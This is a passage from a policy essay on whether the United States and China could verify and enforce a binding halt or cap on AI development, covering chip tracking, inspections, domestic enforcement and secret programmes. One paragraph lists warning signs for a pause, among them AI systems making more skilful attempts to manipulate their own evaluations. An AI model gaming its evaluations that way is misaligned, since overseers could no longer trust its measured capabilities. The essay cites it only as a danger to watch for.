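In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a National Institute for Public Policy paper, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the comparison between AI and weapons. They argue that arms control works by counting things and limiting their number, but AI is a general capability, closer to industrial strength. The same model can write a legal brief, help with a phishing attack or work on protein design, and an inspector checking the inventory could not tell these uses apart. They see no way to limit computing time, model weights or engineering talent through inspections.

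This is a good argument against a treaty that bans only harmful uses of AI, but it is weaker against one that limits large training runs, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep advanced chips out of China, including chips already in circulation, which would also require tracking them. They concede that current controls have gaps. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. If governments can close those gaps, some of the same tracking could support a treaty, although China would still have to admit inspectors to its own sites.

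The R Street Institute thinks a compliant research program would look exactly like one that broke the rules, and advises the United States to talk to China but sign nothing. Talks could still produce voluntary norms and ways to communicate in a crisis, though the institute fears they will drift into binding limits that only one side obeys. That is a reasonable objection to signing a treaty before the verification technology exists, but much of it would disappear if inspectors could reliably check large training runs.

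Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, replies that an agreement does not need trust or perfect verification. It only has to make cheating likely enough to be detected, and the consequences serious enough, that each government prefers to comply. She would also have governments agree in advance on when to slow AI development, instead of negotiating a permanent limit on its pace. The warning signs might include AI doing more AI research by itself, more skillful attempts by AI to manipulate its evaluations, or an unusual jump in computing use. Developers would have to pause specified kinds of work when the signs showed that dangers were developing faster than safeguards.

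An agreement to halt only when warning signs appear might be easier to accept than an immediate halt, since neither country would have to stop anything until then. It could be harder to check, because inspectors can look for chips in buildings but would need companies to reveal how much of their research AI does. If the signs appeared first in an American model, the United States would have to stop its own companies while Chinese ones continued, unless the agreement made both sides stop together.

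Whether a government would detect cheating "in time" also depends on who is ahead. Suppose the American lead is eight months and it takes six months to discover a secret program. If China cheats for six months while the United States complies, the United States is still about two months ahead when it finds out. If the United States cheats, its lead grows to 14 months before China can respond. The same inspections would therefore reassure Washington more than Beijing, which gives the country that is behind another reason to refuse.

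### Binding companies and agencies

Each country doubts that the other would enforce the rules at home. Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts and officials would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They cite China's record on trade agreements and Soviet violations of arms treaties. The Chinese broadcaster's post complained that the United States wanted to restrict Chinese models before investigating and auditing companies like Anthropic.

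The US government has shown that it can stop an American company from releasing a model. It used export controls to keep two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks and had OpenAI limit the release of another model. The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto secret licensing system and notes that it exempts Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. But these measures controlled releases, and a company can keep training a model it isn't allowed to sell. A lasting ban on training would probably need an act of Congress, and AI companies have money and political influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

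China's government can probably stop its AI companies more quickly than the American government can, since it does not have to worry about elections or independent courts. But outsiders would find it harder to confirm that it had done so, because China has fewer ways for news of violations to get out. When an American company breaks the rules, employees may resign in public, state officials may investigate and newspapers may publish internal warnings.

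Armies and intelligence agencies are the hardest organizations to bind in either country. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons is a weak precedent. McGuire thinks there is no other military use in which both governments would willingly give up AI's advantages, and requiring a human to take part in a military decision does not limit how capable the AI may be. Neither president has offered to let foreign inspectors into a military data center.

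### The likeliest pattern

Neither government meets all of these conditions, so they are unlikely to agree to a binding halt soon. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, describes agreements about AI and nuclear weapons as more promising than rebuilding Cold War treaties among three nuclear powers. Such agreements could reduce the risk of war but would not restrict most AI development.

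Orion ended when it lost the government money it depended on. AI development would probably not end that way if the two governments signed a halt, because AI companies have customers and investors. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding in September. Investors could lose interest, and Chinese AI stocks fell 40 percent between June and early November, according to Mahmood. But if a financial crash ended a project and a treaty followed, the treaty would deserve little of the credit.

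A limit is also unlikely to make AI lose its value. The treaty's cap left Safeguard too small to do its main job, but an AI model that cannot legally grow would still be useful to companies and armies. Under a cap, developers would more likely work on whatever remained legal, such as better software around existing models, much as navies turned to cruisers after 1922.

Secret continuation is the most likely outcome if governments sign a full halt before they can verify it. The equipment would have legal uses, as it did in the Soviet biological weapons program, and the most secret sites would get the lightest inspections. Officials in Washington and Beijing could easily believe that the other side was continuing its AI work in secret, and this suspicion would add to the temptation to cheat, as it did for the Soviet Union. The United States would find it harder to hide a project that needed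 many people from private companies, some of whom have already resigned or spoken out over safety. Either country could more easily hide a small government team with a few thousand chips.
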